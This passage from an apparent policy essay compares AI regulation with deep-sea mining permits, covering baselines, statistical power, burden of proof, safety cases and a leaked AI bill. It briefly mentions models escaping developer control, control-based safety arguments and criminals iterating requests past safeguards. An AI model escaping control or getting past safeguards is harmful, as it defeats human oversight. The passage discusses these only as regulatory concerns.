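The seabed contractors seeking permits also pay for most of this research. Mongabay's *Antithetical to science* (2021) reports that a laboratory working with a mining company could receive up to $2.9 million. Lisa Levin, an oceanographer at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told Mongabay that an independent scientist on a company's ship would need to have "no financial affiliation in any way shape or form". Much of the field does not meet that standard. Scientific American's *How Will Deep-Sea Mining, which Trump Just Fast-Tracked, Change the Ocean Forever?* reports that contractors are in many instances funding the scientists now racing to collect data. One of these funders is The Metals Company, the parent of Nauru Ocean Resources.

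The companies can reasonably reply that ships are expensive, that few public bodies will pay for them, and that it seems fair to charge the people who hope to profit. The scientists often publish their findings, some of which are awkward for their sponsors.

A company that pays for a baseline study can get a reassuring answer without anyone faking data. It can take so few samples that even a large decline would not be statistically significant, then report that it found no significant effect. It can also choose a hardy species as its indicator, or put the comparison site where animals were already scarce. Each choice might look defensible on its own, which makes this kind of bias harder to catch than fraud.

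The best protection is to let someone else repeat the analysis. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) asks contractors to submit raw data, store specimens in museums or similar collections, and make environmental data freely available within four years of a cruise. Its 2025 policy paper describes the environmental data in its database as open to everyone. But in July 2026 the Commission found that some contractors had withheld data, saying that it was confidential, that they owned the intellectual property, or that they were waiting for a journal to publish it. Confidentiality was a poor reason to withhold data, because the ISA already had procedures for handling confidential data.

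AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they test their own models. However, it can be easier to have someone other than the applicant measure the baseline. A developer has a reason to exaggerate human error, since a high rate makes its agent look good. A regulator that wants to know how often hospital schedulers double-book an operating theatre can instead ask hospitals that have not applied to use an agent. They may be embarrassed by their mistakes, but exaggerating them would not win them a permit. Four years would also be far too long to wait for AI data.

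### What to compare an AI system with

The regulator needs to know how often some harms already happen, whoever causes them. Before deciding whether to permit a voice-cloning tool, it would want to know how many people lose money to callers pretending to be relatives. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. That total excludes unreported losses and doesn't measure how much of the fraud involved AI. A rise in reported losses after the tool's release might come from the tool, other tools, or better reporting.

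When an AI system takes over a job, the natural comparison is with whoever does the job now, usually a person with software and often a colleague who checks the result. Researchers who compare models with people tend to use a simpler baseline. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of these human baselines and found enough weaknesses to propose a checklist for future ones. It matters whether the people were professionals or paid participants recruited online, how long they had, and whether they could use their normal tools, because a model that reads contracts better than rushed amateurs may still be worse at it than a law firm.

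Assessing misuse requires another comparison, because someone who wants to do harm could try without the model. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. If a model's explanation of how to culture a dangerous virus is no better than a library book's, it adds little risk. The regulator therefore has to measure what people achieve without the model as well as what information the model can provide.

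In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of this kind. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. With the model, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people on each side of each comparison, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

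Written answers are also a poor substitute for laboratory work. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a later trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for up to eight weeks. Four of the 77 with language models finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. This suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. The trial can't rule out a smaller benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded, and it did not test experts or later models.

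Marginal risk also depends on the reference date, because small increases add up. If five companies release models in turn and each model raises an amateur's chance of success by two percentage points, together they have added ten. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There is a case for this, since holding back a model prevents less harm if an equivalent is already available. But a regulator that reasons this way also needs to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what amateurs could do before the first of the five came out.

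### The disputed benchmark for driverless cars

Even for driverless cars, which have an unusually good baseline, the comparison with human drivers depends on which human crashes the analyst counts. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, and 32 per cent of those that injure someone, are never reported to police. By contrast, driverless cars record nearly everything, and a federal order has required the companies to report crashes to the agency since 2021.

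Suppose a fleet has eight property-damage crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have four, according to police records. The fleet looks twice as dangerous as human drivers. But if police record only 40 per cent of human drivers' crashes, those drivers would have had ten, and the fleet crashes 20 per cent less often. A regulator would have to settle the correction for under-reporting before seeing the fleet's results, or each side will choose the one that suits it.

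Insurance claims avoid part of this problem, because people claim for many crashes that they never report to the police. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those expected from human drivers. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers. The advantage remained large when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent cars, which have better brakes and warning systems than the average car.

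A company with an interest in the result helped produce it, but a poor choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain differences that large, though it could explain smaller ones. Drunk drivers cause a large share of deadly crashes, so a fleet could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than a sober one. The right comparison depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Someone who takes a driverless taxi home from a bar might have driven drunk, while a commuter might have taken a train, which is safer than travelling by car.

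The human baseline also has to come from similar roads. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so comparing a city fleet with a national average that includes motorway driving makes the fleet look worse than it should. Waymo's researchers have adjusted for this by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same cities, and more recently by giving extra weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Each adjustment makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer human crashes to estimate the rate from.

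None of this shows whether the fleet causes more or fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, 25.3 million miles of driving would result in only 0.3 deaths on average, so a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would probably still have had none.

### Incident reports

Most AI systems have no equivalent of police and insurance records. The closest thing is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about things that went wrong, built mostly from news stories. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that the database recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023.

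Far more people used AI in 2024, and journalists paid it more attention, so the 56 per cent rise in recorded incidents doesn't mean that AI became 56 per cent more dangerous. If use doubled, for example, the number of incidents per use fell by 22 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, because the database doesn't count the uses in which nothing went wrong. Journalists are also more likely to report strange or dramatic incidents than an agent paying the wrong supplier.

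The archive is more useful for deciding what to measure. If a regulator finds twenty reports of customer-service chatbots inventing refund policies, it knows to check for invented policies when another company applies. It can then ask companies for the number of conversations as well as the number of mistakes. Even the federal crash reports for driverless cars lack the equivalent figure, miles driven, so analysts have to get it elsewhere, often from the company.

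Reporting rules can create a baseline over time if they stay the same. When a law first requires reports, the count jumps because companies start looking for harms. The count may take a year or two to settle, and people would blame an AI agent introduced during that period for a rise caused by the new reporting requirement.

### How an AI baseline goes out of date

A seabed survey from 2015 is probably still useful, because the deep sea changes slowly. Office work may look quite different after two years, as staff learn new tools, criminals try new methods, and a model that was state of the art in the original comparison may by then be included free in spreadsheet software. The regulator can still use the old record to see how people worked before AI, but not to predict what would happen if it refused the next permit.

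How well people work without AI can also change after they start using it. In August 2025, researchers reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. Before the clinics introduced the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the system and in about 25 per cent of those they examined with it.

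A regulator who measured unaided doctors only after the system was introduced would conclude that it helped, since 25 is more than 22.4. Measured against the earlier record, however, it seems to have made results worse. A late baseline can therefore make a possible harm look like a benefit. The study was not a randomised trial, and differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

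Sometimes the comparison group can't be rebuilt. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They expected AI to make them faster, but it made them 19 per cent slower. METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it said it was changing the design, partly because some programmers did not want to work without AI, even on half their tasks. Others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help.

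The programmers who still agree to work without AI are probably unusual, and so are the tasks they offer. Higher pay might bring some of the others back, but they would be out of practice at working without it. The same will happen to translators, schedulers and bookkeepers. For a job that AI has barely reached, a regulator can still measure how often people make serious mistakes and keep the records. For other jobs, it will have to search old files, or find workplaces that adopted AI late and ask why.

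### How much evidence it takes to notice a doubling

Suppose a hospital's schedulers double-book an operating theatre once in 10,000 bookings. An AI agent takes over, and the regulator wants to know whether it makes this mistake at least twice as often. How many bookings must the agent handle before the regulator can tell?

The regulator first has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of judging an agent worse than the staff when it is not, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is twice as bad. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power.

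If mistakes happen independently, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, the usual pattern for counts of rare events. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the average is. If N is the number of mistakes expected at the old rate, an agent that is twice as bad will make about 2N. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above √N. To catch the bad agent 80 per cent of the time, √(2N) must be another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. The gap between the two square roots, which equals 0.414 × √N, must therefore be at least 2.49 × ½, or about 1.24, so N must be at least about 9.

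The agent must therefore handle 90,000 bookings, enough for the staff to have made nine mistakes. The regulator would raise the alarm at 15 double-bookings. An agent as good as the staff would reach 15 about 4 per cent of the time, and one with twice the staff's error rate would reach it about 79 per cent of the time.

This assumes that someone knows the staff's rate. If nobody does, the regulator has to estimate both rates, and chance affects both counts. That doubles the variance of the difference, so N doubles to about 18 in each group. The staff then have to handle 180,000 bookings and the agent another 180,000.

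| | Rate for staff already known | Rate for staff unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes expected at the old rate, per group | 9 | 18 |
| Bookings by staff | none needed | 180,000 |
| Bookings by the agent | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 360,000 |

The missing baseline makes the study four times as large and doubles the number of patients whose operations depend on an agent that may be dangerous. If the agent is twice as bad, it will cause about 18 extra double-bookings before the regulator can be reasonably sure of it, compared with nine if someone had measured the old rate.

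Old records are valuable even when they are imperfect. If the hospital has reliable files on ten times as many bookings as the agent will handle, N falls to about 10, which is nearly as low as if the rate were known exactly. Smaller increases are much harder to detect. With a known rate, N is about 31 for a 50 per cent increase and about 650 for a 10 per cent increase. Detecting a 10 per cent increase would take 6.5 million bookings, so a regulator that can't accept an increase of that size will need some other way of checking the agent.

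In practice, the regulator will usually need more bookings than this. An agent's mistakes may come in groups, because one faulty rule can double-book twenty theatres in a night. If grouping makes the variance of the count three times its average, the regulator needs three times as many bookings. The comparison will also be biased if staff fix half of their own double-bookings without recording them, while the software logs every one of the agent's. An agent exactly as good as the staff will then look twice as bad, and collecting more data will only make the regulator more confident in that wrong conclusion.

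Seabed surveys face the same problem. Amon and colleagues cite a simulation in which detecting a severe ecological decline took at least five sets of photographs, each showing 500 to 750 large animals. That meant photographing up to 11,500 square metres at one location, plus more at the comparison site. They warn that a finding of "no effect" from a smaller survey could give false assurance.

For a disaster that happens once in 50 years, it would take 450 years to observe nine background events, and for one that has never happened there is no rate to double. In either case, the regulator can't answer the question by counting events and would have to rely on tests of what the system can do and on arguments about how the disaster might happen.

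### Recognising a bad baseline

An applicant that reports "no significant difference" without giving the smallest difference it could have detected has probably not looked hard enough. A comparison group that first appears in the final report is also suspicious, as is a counting method that changed halfway through. A single average can also mislead. A hospital that reports one double-booking per 10,000 may have had none for eleven months and a cluster in August, when temporary staff covered for people on holiday. Whether an agent that starts in September looks better or worse than August's staff will depend on how the hospital spreads the mistakes over time.

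The 2022 paper on baseline quality proposes criteria for the seabed, including clear objectives, disclosed statistical power and published results. With some changes they would suit AI as well. A regulator could put these questions to any applicant:

1. Did you write down which harm you would count, and how, before you collected the data?
2. Do the records cover the same places, people and tasks as the permit, including the difficult ones?
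3. How many hectares, miles or tasks does each count of harm come from?
4. How much did the figure vary from month to month or year to year before the activity began?
5. Which comparison group will the activity leave untouched, and did the two groups change together beforehand?
6. What is the smallest increase in harm that you would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting?
7. Will people look equally hard for mistakes before and after the change?
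8. Who without a stake in the permit can get the raw data and repeat the analysis?
9. When will the baseline be too old to use, and what new tool or change in working practice would make it so sooner?

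## Deciding who must prove what

Even with a well-specified baseline, a regulator will often have to decide before the evidence is clear, so it needs to settle the burden and the standard of proof beforehand.

Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent has handled 10,000 bookings and made one double-booking, which matches the staff's rate. With only one mistake to count, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's rate runs from about one-fortieth of the staff's rate to five and a half times it. On this evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses, whether the company has to show that the agent is no worse than the staff or the regulator has to show that it is worse. Now suppose the agent has handled a million bookings and made 50 double-bookings, where the staff would have made 100. The interval runs from about 37 to 66 double-bookings, entirely below the staff's 100, so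 the agent passes whoever has the burden.

The standard of proof determines how often the burden of proof matters. In most civil lawsuits, the side with the burden only has to be more likely right than wrong, so the burden decides the case only when both possibilities are equally likely. If a regulator demands 95 per cent certainty, the side with the burden loses even when it is 90 per cent likely to be right. When data are scarce, hardly anyone can reach 95 per cent, so the other side nearly always wins.

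People who call for "strong evidence" in AI policy often don't say who must supply it. For nearly every new model, requiring strong evidence of safety would lead to the opposite decision from requiring strong evidence of danger.

### Conflicting signals in the law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea never states who has to prove what about a proposed mine. Article 145 requires the measures necessary for "effective protection" of the marine environment from mining. *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025) notes that this includes preventing damage to plants and animals. The article seems to favour the objectors, because the International Seabed Authority (ISA) can hardly ensure protection from effects that nobody understands. But Article 162(2)(x) has the ISA's Council close areas to mining where "substantial evidence" indicates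 a risk of serious harm, which seems to favour the mining company.

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because Article 162(2)(x) is about closing an area to every miner, whatever equipment they use. A lack of substantial evidence is a reason to keep the area open, but not to approve a particular mine there. The evidence also only has to indicate a *risk*. We don't know how many animals the sediment would kill far from the vehicle, but everyone agrees that mining removes the nodules on which many animals live. Objectors could argue that this is already substantial evidence.

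The ISA's voting rules favour approval. Once the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's chambers, which are groups of members that vote separately. Some chambers have only four members, so two states in one of them could block a rejection that nearly all the others supported. The burden of proof therefore matters most in the Commission.

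In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. The ISA's Council had requested it after Nauru, which wanted to sponsor a company, asked how much liability it would take on. The Chamber concluded that a sponsor must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient. Plausible indications are much easier to find than substantial evidence. A state that ignored them would breach its duty of *due diligence*, which is to make a serious effort to prevent harm. The Chamber added that riskier activities require greater diligence.

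The Chamber did not go so far as to make mining companies prove that their mining is safe. To support precaution, it quoted part of a sentence from the International Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. It left out the rest of the sentence, where the court said that precaution does not necessarily reverse the burden of proof. Due diligence is also a duty to try, so a sponsor might satisfy it by insisting on better studies and closer monitoring, without refusing the mine.

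Some legal scholars read the law more strictly. The ISA's exploration regulations require the ISA and sponsoring states to apply precaution. Singh and Jaeckel, in *Undermining by Mining?*, interpret this as a duty to postpone an activity, where necessary, until "sufficient baseline information" exists. Berman, Owley and Broad, in *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining*, argue that international law prohibits mining unless scientific evidence shows that biodiversity can be adequately protected, and conclude that the law requires a moratorium. Both readings put the burden of proof on the mining side, but they leave much of the standard of proof open because people can disagree about what counts as "sufficient" or "adequate".

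### Two seabed mines in New Zealand

A 2012 New Zealand act covering the waters and seabed beyond the country's territorial sea requires officials to favour caution and environmental protection when their information is uncertain or inadequate. If that would probably mean refusing consent for an activity, they must first consider adaptive management, which means permitting the activity on terms that they revise as monitoring shows its effects.

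Trans-Tasman Resources wanted to dredge iron-rich sand from 66 square kilometres of shallow seabed off South Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. It planned to dig up as much as 50 million tonnes a year, keep about a tenth and return the rest to the sea, which would create a cloud of sediment. In June 2014 a committee of the Environmental Protection Authority refused consent and called the application premature. The committee was too unsure of the effects to approve the mine, though it had not established that the mine would do serious damage.

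Chatham Rock Phosphate wanted to collect phosphate nodules for fertiliser from the Chatham Rise, an undersea ridge east of the South Island, at a depth of about 400 metres. Its application failed in February 2015 for a somewhat different reason. A second committee was unsure how sediment would affect the neighbouring seabed, but it had little doubt that dredging would destroy communities of protected corals in the mined areas. It did not think any conditions could prevent this or that the modest economic benefits justified it. The burden of proof mattered less here because the known harm was already a good reason to refuse.

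Trans-Tasman Resources redid its sediment modelling and applied again in 2016. The four members of a new committee split evenly, and in August 2017 the chair's casting vote gave the company a 35-year consent. The conditions required at least two years of environmental monitoring before mining could begin, so the company would have collected much of its baseline data after it had permission.

Māori tribes, conservation groups and fishing interests challenged the consent. The High Court quashed it in 2018, the Court of Appeal reached the same result for different reasons in 2020, and the Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal in September 2021. A majority of the Supreme Court's judges treated protection from pollution as a minimum that economic benefits could not outweigh. If the sediment discharge might cause material harm, the committee could weigh the benefits only after it was satisfied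 that conditions would avoid the harm, reduce it until it was no longer material, or repair it within a reasonable time. The committee had too little information about seabirds and marine mammals to know whether its conditions would work.

This ruling effectively put the burden of proof on the company. It also made applying more expensive, since a company must pay for a baseline study without knowing whether it will be allowed to mine. But without that study, the committee would have had to promise that its conditions would protect animals it knew little about. An AI regulator would make that mistake if it allowed an agent into hospitals on condition that someone later find out whether the safeguards worked.

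The Supreme Court sent the application back for reconsideration. The company withdrew in March 2024, partway through the new hearing, and turned to a fast-track law that Parliament passed that December. Under this law, a panel can refuse a project if its adverse effects are out of proportion to its regional or national benefits. This rule is more favorable to the company, because benefits might now outweigh harm that would have been decisive under the Supreme Court's test. The panel's draft decision in February 2026 was still to refuse, partly because of the risks to marine mammals and seabirds. The panel had far more evidence than the 2014 committee, which may be why it reached the same answer under a weaker test.

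### Making developers show that their systems are safe

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose requiring AI developers to show that a high-risk system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and correctable before anyone may use it. They argue that regulators have relied too much on acting after harm occurs, when the people affected often have no way to get redress.

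This rule gives developers a reason to look for harm and supply evidence, because missing evidence counts against them. If it counted against the regulator instead, a developer might do better by not investigating anything awkward. Developers can also test their own models more cheaply than anyone else, and they control outsiders' access. It also seems fair that a company should justify a risk it will profit from, especially when the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.

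Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use. If the rules required such proof, a strict regulator would have to refuse every model, while a lenient one might approve models based on how much paperwork their developers submitted.

A *safety case* makes the burden more manageable. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator might claim that its crew could escape a fire, then support this with evidence about alarms, escape routes and lifeboats. The regulator can check each part and look for dangers the operator left out.

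*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how a developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to. Some of these arguments don't depend on counting past harms, so they help when the baseline is missing. If a bookkeeping agent can prepare payments but only a person can send them, the developer can argue that the agent cannot empty an account on its own. The developer doesn't need to know how often human bookkeepers pay the wrong supplier, but it does need evidence that the person checks the payments before sending them.

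OpenAI is working towards this approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It offered some initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that could serve as evidence in a safety case, including isolating models during research and closely monitoring their behaviour when staff use them.

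If OpenAI makes its engineers argue their case before training continues, that will be an improvement, but it won't be a legal burden of proof. OpenAI would judge its own argument, and it could change the standard if a competitor got ahead.

A safety case can also fail when several organisations work on it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with involvement from the Ministry of Defence and the contractor QinetiQ. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people working on it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and they wrote the safety case to document that belief.

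### Making the government show danger

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues instead that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. He says society can deal with other problems as they arise.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on officials. An official who approves a dangerous product may face a parliamentary inquiry, but nobody can name the people who would have lived if the official had approved a useful one. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse too often, and putting the burden on them corrects for this. People also learn about many harms only through use, so a developer who must supply evidence before deployment may never be able to get it. And it seems unreasonable to make a company prove that its agent is no worse than human workers when nobody has counted the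 workers' mistakes.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) adds that precaution can distort regulators' priorities and justify protectionism. It also argues that risk rules developed for older, data-heavy AI systems suit language models badly, and that case-based rules for specific applications would probably work better. Regulating specific uses is sensible, since they are also the easiest to compare with a baseline. But even a rule that covers only hospital scheduling has to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses when there are too few bookings to judge the system.

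Critics also object that precaution is incoherent. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that refusing a technology creates risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks would forbid every choice. This is a strong objection to a rule requiring regulators to refuse anything uncertain, but it is weaker against the milder principle in international law that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat.

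Dietary supplements in the United States show what can go wrong when the government has the burden of proof. Drug companies have to prove that their products are safe, but since 1994 the FDA has had to prove that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale. In 1997 the agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant, after reports of heart attacks and strokes among people who took it. Congress's auditors found the reports too weak to support the specific limits, and in 2000 the agency withdrew most of the proposal. It had reports of harm but no reliable count of users, and some users would have fallen ill anyway. The lack of data benefited sellers, who could keep selling ephedra until the agency banned it in 2004.

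### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would put the burden of proof on the government and set a demanding standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The threatened harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

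The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself but would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

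*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the general approach. Cimino compared it with emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards, and argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, since the government had already used export controls to force two of its models out of public access. But Cimino agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

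Mowshowitz objects that officials can get a temporary order against a workplace hazard without first notifying the employer. He also thinks the comparison understates the danger, because a mistake with an advanced model might be impossible to undo. He would have the government block the model first and argue afterwards. The reported Senate draft, which would leave companies to challenge a decision in court, seems closer to his approach.

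The Commerce Department would find the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft especially hard to meet because it would lack information. Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Stanciuc reports that the developer could also pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, but Hashim points out that they could certify themselves as qualified. The department might therefore have to prove its case against a developer with evidence gathered by an evaluator the developer had hired.

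Anthropic took the damage thresholds from California law, where they help define which risks a developer has to plan for and report. Using 50 casualties to decide which risks a company must write about is very different from requiring proof of that much imminent harm before anyone can intervene. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and Cimino acknowledged that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds too.

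Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. Those provisions could prevent harm without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous.

### When demands for evidence cause delay

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence can leave some AI risks systematically neglected. Companies control much of the information. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades calling for more research while people went on smoking. Researchers can also study harms more readily when they are easy to measure or have happened before, so regulators who wait for the same quality of evidence about every risk will tend to act on the familiar ones and ignore the rest.

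One reply is that tobacco is a convenient example because we now know it was dangerous. People have also feared technologies that turned out to be mostly harmless, and regulating those early would have imposed costs without preventing much harm. A regulator deciding today can't tell which group an AI system belongs to.

But Casper and his co-authors argue for first rules that produce evidence, not for bans on whatever regulators fear. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, documenting them and reporting incidents. If the danger turns out to be small, a reporting rule will have been a much smaller burden than a ban. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), also want policy to encourage the production of evidence. The two groups therefore disagree less about disclosure than about how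 much regulators should do before they have the evidence.

Disclosure rules cost small companies relatively more, and a reporting form will tend to miss harms that its drafters weren't worried about. Even so, it makes sense to require less evidence before ordering a company to measure something than before refusing it a permit. A few credible reports that an agent pays the wrong suppliers seem like enough reason to make its developer start counting the errors.

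### Letting the stakes set the standard

A regulator could also vary its demands according to how bad a mistake would be. The maker of a spelling tool could launch it unless someone showed it was dangerous, while a company whose model might help people build biological weapons would have to show it was safe. The Seabed Disputes Chamber similarly called for greater diligence in riskier activities.

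A short calculation shows how much stricter the standard should become. Let B be the benefit of permitting a system that turns out to be safe, and L the net loss from permitting one that turns out to be harmful. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, and count refusal as zero. The expected value of permitting it is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when B is greater than p × (B + L). The regulator should therefore permit the system if:

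p < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss is 99 times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. The regulator should then refuse a system that is 98 per cent likely to be safe, because the 2 per cent chance of harm makes the expected loss about twice the expected benefit.

| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
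| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% |

Courts follow roughly the same logic. The civil standard of "more likely than not" makes sense if mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

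The rule requires each side to state its assumptions. Someone who wants to permit a risky model can argue that harm is unlikely, that the loss would be small or that the benefit is large, and others can dispute that claim. The benefit should include harm that the system would prevent. If an agent would stop some of the double-bookings that staff now make, refusing to deploy it leaves patients exposed to them.

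But the rule doesn't remove the burden of proof, because someone still has to estimate p. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and credible estimates of p range from 0.1 to 5 per cent. A developer can't show that p is below the limit, and the government can't show that it is above. The regulator could act on its own best estimate, but Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities apply here too. For the worst risks, it seems reasonable to put the burden on the developer, who is better able to narrow the range.

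If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, the limit falls to zero and the regulator has to refuse any system with the slightest chance of causing it. The same reasoning could forbid refusal if the system had some chance of preventing extinction from another cause. The calculation is more useful when people can estimate the loss at least roughly. It also treats the decision as final, so it leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

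Adding up benefits and losses also hides who gains and who loses. A company and its customers may get most of B while strangers suffer most of L. A regulator that thinks this is unfair could give more weight to losses suffered by people who had no choice, which would lower the limit.

### What a clean record can show

A developer may try to meet its burden by pointing out that people have used its system many times without harm. The *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how much this proves. If nothing has gone wrong in n independent uses, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n.

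Suppose harm occurs at a rate r per use. The chance that one use is harmless is 1 − r, so the chance that all n uses are harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so a clean record would be unlikely if the rate were higher than 3/n.

After 300,000 harm-free uses, the limit is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. That would be impressive for a tool that a few hundred people use, but a popular system might have 10 million uses in a day. Its clean record would then be consistent with up to 100 harmful incidents a day.

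The gap is much wider for catastrophes. The 1 per cent limit in the earlier example applies to the whole deployment, while the rule of three gives a rate per use. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe below 1 per cent over 10 million uses, the rate has to be below about 1 in a billion. Showing this from a trial alone would take 3 billion harm-free uses, 300 times as many as the deployment itself. Nobody can run a trial that large, so a developer would need a different kind of argument, such as evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause the catastrophe.

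A clean record doesn't show that the system is safer than people, either, if nobody measured how often people caused the same harm. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who popularised the rule among doctors in 1983, called their paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The calculation assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future ones. Neither is true of deliberate misuse. A criminal may try thousands of requests until one gets past a model's safeguards, then share that request with others, so 300,000 requests from ordinary customers are weak evidence of what criminals can get the model to do. Giving the model a new tool or fine-tuning it can also make the old record irrelevant.

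Most importantly, someone has to notice the harm. If reviewers catch one harmful incident in ten, 300,000 uses without a reported incident rule out only rates above about 1 in 10,000. If they checked only for double-bookings, the clean record puts no limit on how often the agent leaked patients' names.

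## Weighing delay against permission now

A regulator that is unsure about a system can also delay its decision, an option the B / (B + L) rule leaves out.

The timing is hard to judge because AI changes faster than anyone can gather evidence about its effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the *evidence dilemma* in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts. They warn that policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed.

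"Waiting" here means leaving companies free to release their models in the meantime. Where companies need a permit, waiting instead keeps the system out of use while someone studies it. The public avoids the risk during that time, but the people the system would have helped go without it.

### What a year's wait is worth

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions such as whether to develop wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development of land whose value people were still learning. They showed that a positive expected profit is not enough to justify building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because building gives up the chance to act on what people learn later.

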